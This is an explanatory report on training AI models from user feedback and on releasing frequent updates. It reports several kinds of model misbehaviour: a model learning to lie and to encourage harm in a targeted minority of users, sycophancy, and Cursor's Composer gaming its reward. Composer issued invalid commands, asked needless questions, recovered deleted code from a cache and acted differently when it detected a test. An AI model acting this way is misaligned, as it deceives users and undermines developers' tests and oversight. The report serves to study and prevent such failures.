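Training for approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn to lie to users and to encourage them to harm themselves. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up to especially good replies and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, the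 method later used in the MIT study of feedback poisoning, and then repeated the process with the new version.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with faulty software | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
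| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if the user had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model picked up these habits within a few rounds, although nobody had programmed it to deceive and its original safety training discouraged such behavior. Larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion weights, learned similar habits.

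Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from how they described themselves, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This received more approval than treating everybody alike. The problem was also almost invisible in averages, because 98% of conversations looked fine.

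After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a sample of conversations. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the vulnerable group was probably larger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The 2% in the experiment is different from both groups, as the researchers defined it by how users rated replies.

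The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy frequently showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original, so OpenAI's new tests might miss such behaviour too.

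The experiment used simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that letting real people talk to such models would have been unethical and expensive. They wrote the rules by which the simulated users gave ratings, and acknowledge that the rules for the risky-choice setting were unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a model can learn if some users reward it for harmful behaviour, but doesn't measure how many users would do so. Commercial training also combines approval with other rewards, whereas these models were trained on approval alone until the researchers added their remedies.

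A model has less to exploit when paid annotators rate its answers than when users do. It usually has no information about the annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, however, reveal a lot about the person who will rate the reply.

### How much people prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suspect that users' ratings are also worse than annotators' because someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief still holds that belief when rating the answer, while an independent annotator may not. They conjecture, but have not tested, that models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts become more sycophantic. This concern would apply to nearly every thumbs-up that a chatbot receives.

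The researchers tested how public reward models score answers to a user who suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user got the higher average score. The researchers then took a model without preference training, had it write several answers to each question, and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy when the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it when the reward model favoured correction. Training for approval therefore strengthens whichever tendency the ratings reward, which isn't always flattery.

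In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people's ratings show only a weak preference for agreement. They didn't count agreeing with someone who is right as sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether each claim a user made deserved correction and how far the reply went along with it. They then compared the preferred and rejected answers in three public collections of ratings.

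| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims. The pattern changed when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. In those cases, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Of these collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles ChatGPT's ratings, because ordinary people judge answers to their own questions. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture,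 but the collections differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect after training, as the example with a lead of 0.02 showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed these ratings but did not train a model on them, so their result doesn't rule out ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's behaviour. It does weaken the broader claim that people simply want a chatbot to agree with them.

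They also found that developers can produce sycophancy without any ratings from users. In one experiment, a language model graded answers by rules that another model had written for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, yet the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model's rate of wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% under rules that stressed the values and 36.9% under rules that stressed their opposites. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 at random, stressing the values sometimes raised wrongful agreement and sometimes lowered it.

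Personal information had the largest effect measured in the study, which tested 14 models from several companies, including GPT-4o. Each model received a one-paragraph description of the user, followed by a message that invited it to agree when it shouldn't. Adding the description increased such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about maths and science separated the description from the message, the total increase fell to 2.4 points. The people and messages were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But they make it more plausible that memory added to the flattery in April 2025, as OpenAI thought it had in some cases. Memory can do this without changing the model's weights.

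### What ratings reveal, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users' ratings still have some value. OpenAI considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Meta's annotators agreed with about half of the thumbs-downs given to BlenderBot 3. Han and colleagues tested whether their reward model could predict how people would react to a new version of Meta AI. Across ten versions that had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users later gave hearts. The researchers recommend using the reward model to catch versions that people will like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures a positive tone and is poor at telling true answers from false ones.

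Users also exposed the GPT-4o problem, which OpenAI's tests had missed. The people in the A/B trial had liked HH, but within two days of the full release, users were posting its replies to mock them. These may have been different people, or the same people after using it for longer. Someone who writes that ChatGPT calls every idea brilliant has also noticed a pattern across many answers, each of which might have received a thumbs-up on its own.

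Many people did want the warmer model, though. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. These users had known GPT-4o for months and still preferred it, which is evidence that their approval was more than a momentary reaction to a compliment. Some probably valued its tone but not its false praise. The two are difficult to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Other users may have valued what harmed them, and a developer cannot tell from a rating or a complaint which group a person belongs to.

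OpenAI responded by giving users more choice. In mid-October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT users could soon pick a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The accompanying memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

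## Testing, releasing and reversing frequent updates

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor could release nearly that many versions of its coding model Composer in a day, at one update every five hours. This pace leaves little time to test each version and makes it harder to work out which update caused a problem.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues described Cursor's method in March 2026. Cursor had first used it for Tab, a smaller model that completes code as programmers type, and later applied it to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. At the time, users usually reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor released the updated versions to people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

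The short cycle keeps Composer's training data almost fully on-policy, meaning that nearly all of it comes from the version being trained. This helps prevent overshooting, which Jackson and colleagues give as one reason to avoid old data. Suppose programmers keep rejecting Composer's edits because they are too long, and training on those rejections makes the edits shorter. If Cursor then trained the new version on the same rejections, the edits would get shorter again, perhaps shorter than anybody wanted, because the old data doesn't reflect the fix.

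But using each interaction only once is wasteful. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights while another model tried to persuade it to break its instructions. They varied how many updates each conversation could stay in the training data for. With one common training method, keeping conversations for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them for 50 made training unstable. Self-distillation remained stable at 50. The experiment used only 100 scenarios and no real users, so the best age limit for Composer's data could be very different.

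In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks discussed other drawbacks of live training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts gives a precise signal that isn't available from a real user, who asks once and sees one answer. Processors also stand idle while Cursor waits for fresh data, and a bad version wastes people's time as well as computing power. Cursor therefore teaches Composer most of its skills in simulation and uses live training to refine a model that is already good.

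### What Cursor checks before a release

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tasks in CursorBench come from real coding sessions by the company's engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Other tests cover behaviour that a score for working code would miss. They check how the model handles ambiguous requests, whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question, and how it reacts to an interruption. During Composer 2's training, the engineers ran these evaluations on a frozen copy of the production software so that changes to the editor couldn't affect the scores. CursorBench is the only test that Cursor names in its account of the five-hour cycle, so the company may run the others less often.

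Tests like these can mislead in two ways. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently. Test material can also leak into the training data. This happened with Grok 4.5, a later model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of its own code. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left it out of the published comparison.

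Cursor also ran A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the version in use at the time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest and plausible, but Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error and didn't make clear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor turns into rewards, so this trial may have the same circularity as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o.

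The first measure can improve when the model makes fewer useful edits. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 76, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10, so they keep 86% overall. If Composer stops attempting the risky edits, the figure rises to 95%, but the number of useful edits falls from 86 to 76. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

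### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, so one of Composer's hacks was to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task.

This worked because a broken command could score better than an honest attempt. As an invented example, suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, while a broken command scores nothing because its example is thrown away. Training kept making honest attempts less likely, so broken commands became more likely, even though throwing their examples away didn't directly reinforce them. Cursor solved this by counting broken commands as failures. In the example, a broken command would now score −1,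 which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

Composer's other hack was to ask questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question carried no risk. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the model also began asking questions to put off edits that users might reject. With the same invented scores, a question scores 0, which is higher than the expected score of any edit with less than a 50% chance of success.

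Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in the reward, which they don't explain, kept the incentive to avoid editing from ever reversing. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but have not published the new formula. A small penalty for asking might fix the problem. With a penalty of 0.4, the model in the example would ask only when an edit had less than a 30% chance of success. If the penalty were too high, the model would guess when it should ask.

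Both hacks came from outcomes that Cursor had left without a score. Training favors an outcome that scores zero when the alternative is likely to score below zero. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how to handle every way an interaction can end, including a crash, a refusal, a question and a user who leaves.

### Do users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, so each hack helps developers find a problem to fix.

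Their two examples support this less than one would expect, because they caught the needless questions through monitoring and don't explain how they found the broken commands. Developers can also catch cheating in a simulation. In some training tasks for Composer 2.5, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode (the form in which Java programs run) to reconstruct an outside interface. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company found these tricks with AI monitoring tools, without help from users.

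The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. How much users help depends on whether they notice the fault and mind it.

| Fault | What the user notices | Likely effect on user approval | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken command | The task fails | Falls | Complaints and error counts |
| Needless question | A delay | Falls slightly, if at all | The share of replies that contain an edit |
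| Hidden security flaw | Nothing at first | None | Expert review |
| Flattery | A pleasant answer | Rises | A test written for it |

Code gives users some protection because it eventually has to run. But a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and Cursor hasn't published how long an edit must survive to count as kept. Users' complaints don't reveal flattery, because people who enjoy it send the developer praise instead of bug reports. Complaints also reveal little about a fault that affects few people, such as the 2% whom the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to single out.

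### Composer since March 2026

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the product's agents still work through the same software.

The training has changed more. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also adopted self-distillation with short hints, much as in OpenClaw-RL, inserting each hint where the model went wrong. This helps with long tasks, where one bad command among hundreds hardly affects the final score. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens from its product, including programmers' interactions with agents, so pooled learning also continued in very large batches. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, reinforcement learning for that later model concentrated on problems that take many hours.

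Cursor doesn't mention live training in its announcements of these three models, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cassano had expected the interval to lengthen anyway. If a task takes six hours, its outcome arrives after the next version has replaced the one that started it, so the data is no longer on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work.

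### How often to update

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the strongest published case for constant updating. They argue that if a deployed system can't reach perfect performance but still receives a useful reward signal, it should never stop learning. A fixed model gets worse over time because users' habits, software libraries and the developer's goals change, and because the system's output changes what its users do next. Occasional retraining restores its performance, which then declines again until the next update. They would like the system itself to decide when and how to update.

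One example is Cursor's Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day and completed an update cycle in about two hours. Live training produced a model that showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative and the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was that Tab interrupted people less.

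The other main example is Lyft, which in 2021 introduced software that learned from completed matches how to assign drivers to passengers. Lyft attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to it. Before introducing it, the company tested it extensively with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old system and the new one. An ordinary A/B test works badly here because when one system sends a driver across town, that driver is no longer available to the other.

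These cases are good evidence for frequent updates but weaker evidence for letting a system decide when to learn. Cursor's engineers designed the cycle and the tests that each Composer checkpoint must pass. Lyft's system learned to estimate the value of possible matches, a much narrower job than answering any question a user might ask. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies usually confine such learning to a small part of an existing system, and that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

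The case for slower releases is that people can test a fixed version thoroughly, list its faults and establish how badly it can behave before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and that retraining by people has its own risks. This is a good argument against never updating a model, but it doesn't show that updating every five hours is better than updating every five weeks.

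Much of the disagreement depends on how far the developer can trust the signal. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to signals that "can be trusted", but their examples of reliable feedback include clicks, revenue and acceptance rates. GPT-4o's approval ratings would have looked just as reliable. If a signal is slightly wrong, updating more often moves the model in the wrong direction faster. Behdin and colleagues also recommend treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned", while keeping a fallback ready in case the learner misbehaves. A developer who takes "evolving rather than versioned" too literally will have trouble keeping that fallback.

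Less frequent updates also leave time to check the training data. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) proposed updating a personal assistant overnight. Another model corrects the day's failed attempts, and software replays each correction to check that it works before the assistant learns from it. They tested this on one simulated user's tasks, not on data pooled from many users. Developers of a shared model could use the same pause to screen out dishonest feedback.

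Fast updates work well for faults that users notice quickly and the developer can easily undo, such as a clumsy edit. They are a poor way to change how a model talks to someone in distress, because the harm may take weeks to appear.

### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test can quickly detect a change in something common. Rare harms are much harder. Suppose the old version does serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new version in 2. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

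n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%. The answer is about 235,000. Even then, the result depends on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. To detect a rise of one tenth instead of a doubling, the developer would need about 16.5 million conversations per group.

A service with a million conversations a day might send 5% of them to the new version and another 5% to a comparison group. Each group would take 4.7 days to reach 235,000 conversations. A developer producing a new version every five hours would have made more than 20 further versions by then.

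This calculation assumes that someone is counting the harm and recognises every case. Suppose the developer uses a classifier that catches every real case but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. The test then has to distinguish about 11 flags per 10,000 conversations from about 12, which takes 1.8 million conversations per group. If people read the flagged conversations, only about 540 across both groups, the requirement falls back to 235,000 per group. The test can't detect a harm that nobody has thought to count, however many conversations it includes. The requirement is also somewhat higher than calculated because several conversations with the same person are not independent.

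### A release procedure

No single check covers all these problems, so a careful developer would combine several.

1. **Fixed behaviour tests.** The developer runs every candidate through the same tests for accuracy, safety, flattery and known reward hacks. Each test needs a counterpart. A model that never edits would pass a test for overeager editing, so the developer must also test whether it edits when it should. Some tests should stay secret and out of the training data.
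2. **Comparison with the last version and the original one.** A loss of 0.1% per update is too small to notice. After a month of five-hour updates, 144 of them, it adds up to 13%. Comparing each candidate with the version before the first live update would reveal this.
3. **Expert review with the power to block.** Experienced people talk to the model at length and read a sample of the answers that changed. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 version of GPT-4o but couldn't stop it. The reviewers' targets shouldn't depend on how many people use the product.
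4. **A small trial.** The developer can begin with a shadow test, in which the new version answers real requests but nobody sees its answers. This reveals errors without exposing anyone to them, but not how people react. For that, the developer needs a small group of users, preferably volunteers who know that they are trying a new version.
5. **Staged release.** The new version might go to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a pause at each stage long enough for slow problems to appear.
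6. **Monitoring.** Engineers track what the model does as well as what users think of it. Cursor's staff, for example, noticed during Composer 2's main training that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used nothing but the command line. They added rewards as needed to correct such habits.
7. **A stop rule.** Before the release, the developer writes down which results will end it and who can act on them. If a model normally edits code in 60% of requests, chance alone will rarely move the share by more than one percentage point in a sample of 10,000. A rule that restores the old version when the share falls below 57% would almost never go off by accident.

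Nobody can do all this every five hours. One compromise is to automate the first two steps for routine updates, and to do a full review every few weeks and whenever the developer changes the reward. Both of Composer's hacks came from faults in the reward, and OpenAI's failed update had added a new reward signal.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier checkpoint can be fast, but the consequences of a bad version last longer. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but consecutive versions differ so little that Fireworks sends only the differences between them. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that swapping the weights interrupts a server for about 30 seconds.

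Some effects of a bad update remain in the developer's own records after the earlier model is restored. While a flattering version is in use, users give its flattery approving ratings. If those ratings stay in the database, the next training run can teach the restored model the same habit. The system may also have stored notes that the bad version wrote about users, and these will affect its replies whichever version is running.

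Frequent updates are also hard to reverse, because each version starts from the one before. Suppose a fault enters at version 40 and the developer discovers it at version 60, four days later. Restoring version 39 removes the fault but also everything useful the model has learned since. The developer can try to recover those improvements by training version 39 on the saved interactions. But later versions produced those interactions, so the data is off-policy, which the short cycle was meant to avoid.

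The bad version's output also spreads. Its code is in customers' programs, and its text is on websites that future models may learn from. The developer may have used the version to write synthetic examples or grade other models. Cursor had to deal with tainted data in its accident with Grok 4.5, although a training error caused the problem, not a bad version. Cursor removed the data for future models but released Grok 4.5 with whatever the model had learned from that data.

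Finally, the users have changed. Programmers may have started writing longer instructions to prevent needless questions, and some people may have grown attached to the version that the developer withdrew. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes people's tastes by repeatedly showing them the same kind of content. Someone used to constant praise might now rate a candid answer lower than before. The restored version could then get worse ratings than it did the first time, and the developer might wrongly take this as a reason to bring the bad version back. No company seems to have published a study of how long such effects last.

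### Data records and detachable adapters

A developer can repair much of the damage to its own data if it records, for every interaction, which checkpoint answered, which reward rules applied and which training runs used the result. Engineers can then find and exclude all the data that came from the bad version, and identify any other models trained on that data.

The records should also include the probability the model assigned to each answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as part of running such systems in production, because it lets the developer correct for the difference between versions. If the bad version gave an answer with a probability of 0.10 and the restored version would give it with a probability of 0.02, training counts that answer at 0.02/0.10, or a fifth of its normal weight. This correction works poorly for long answers. If each of 500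 tokens is 1% less likely under the restored version, the ratio for the whole answer falls below 0.01. Fallah and colleagues calculate the ratio for each token separately and limit how much any one token can change the model.

Keeping detailed records conflicts with protecting privacy. In Gboard's original system, Google deliberately did not log individual phones' updates, so it could discard a whole round of training but could not search for the phone whose update had spoiled it.

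Detachable adapters make it easier to undo the training itself. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition:

W_new = W + B × A

W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and A and B are two much smaller tables whose product is the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has only 16 rows and B only 16 columns, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. These small tables make up the adapter, and detaching it restores the original model exactly. Fallah and colleagues keep all live learning in such an adapter, which their software loads into the running model after each update.

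Separate adapters could also hold what the model learned in different months or from different kinds of feedback. But if the developer trained June's adapter with May's attached, removing May's may stop June's from working properly. A small adapter may also hold less than a full update. Cursor changes all of Composer's weights in each cycle, so it can restore an old checkpoint but can't simply detach one bad update and keep the later ones. Removing an adapter also doesn't fix tainted records or undo changes in users.

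### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions, but only for high-risk systems, which normally exclude coding assistants and general chatbots. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services. A pooled model that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices would usually be covered.

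Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. These arise when a system's biased output influences the data it later learns from. If the hiring model ranks one group of applicants too low, recruiters will see and hire few of them, and training on those decisions will reinforce the low rankings. Developers must also address any loops that remain and guard against attempts to poison the training data.

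Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Repeating the assessment every five hours would be impossible, so the Act includes an exception for systems that continue to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that changes from this learning don't count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The developer of the hiring model might therefore specify which data it can learn from, which weights can change, and which test results would stop an update. Using the model for a new purpose, such as predicting who will resign, would require a new assessment.

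Developers must also monitor these systems after release and report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or violations of fundamental rights. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the risks of continued learning as one reason for this monitoring.

The EU has postponed many of these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The main high-risk rules, which include Article 15, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement doesn't appear to cover Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act. But the Article 43 assessment checks a system against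 the postponed requirements, so in practice developers will have little to assess before the later dates.
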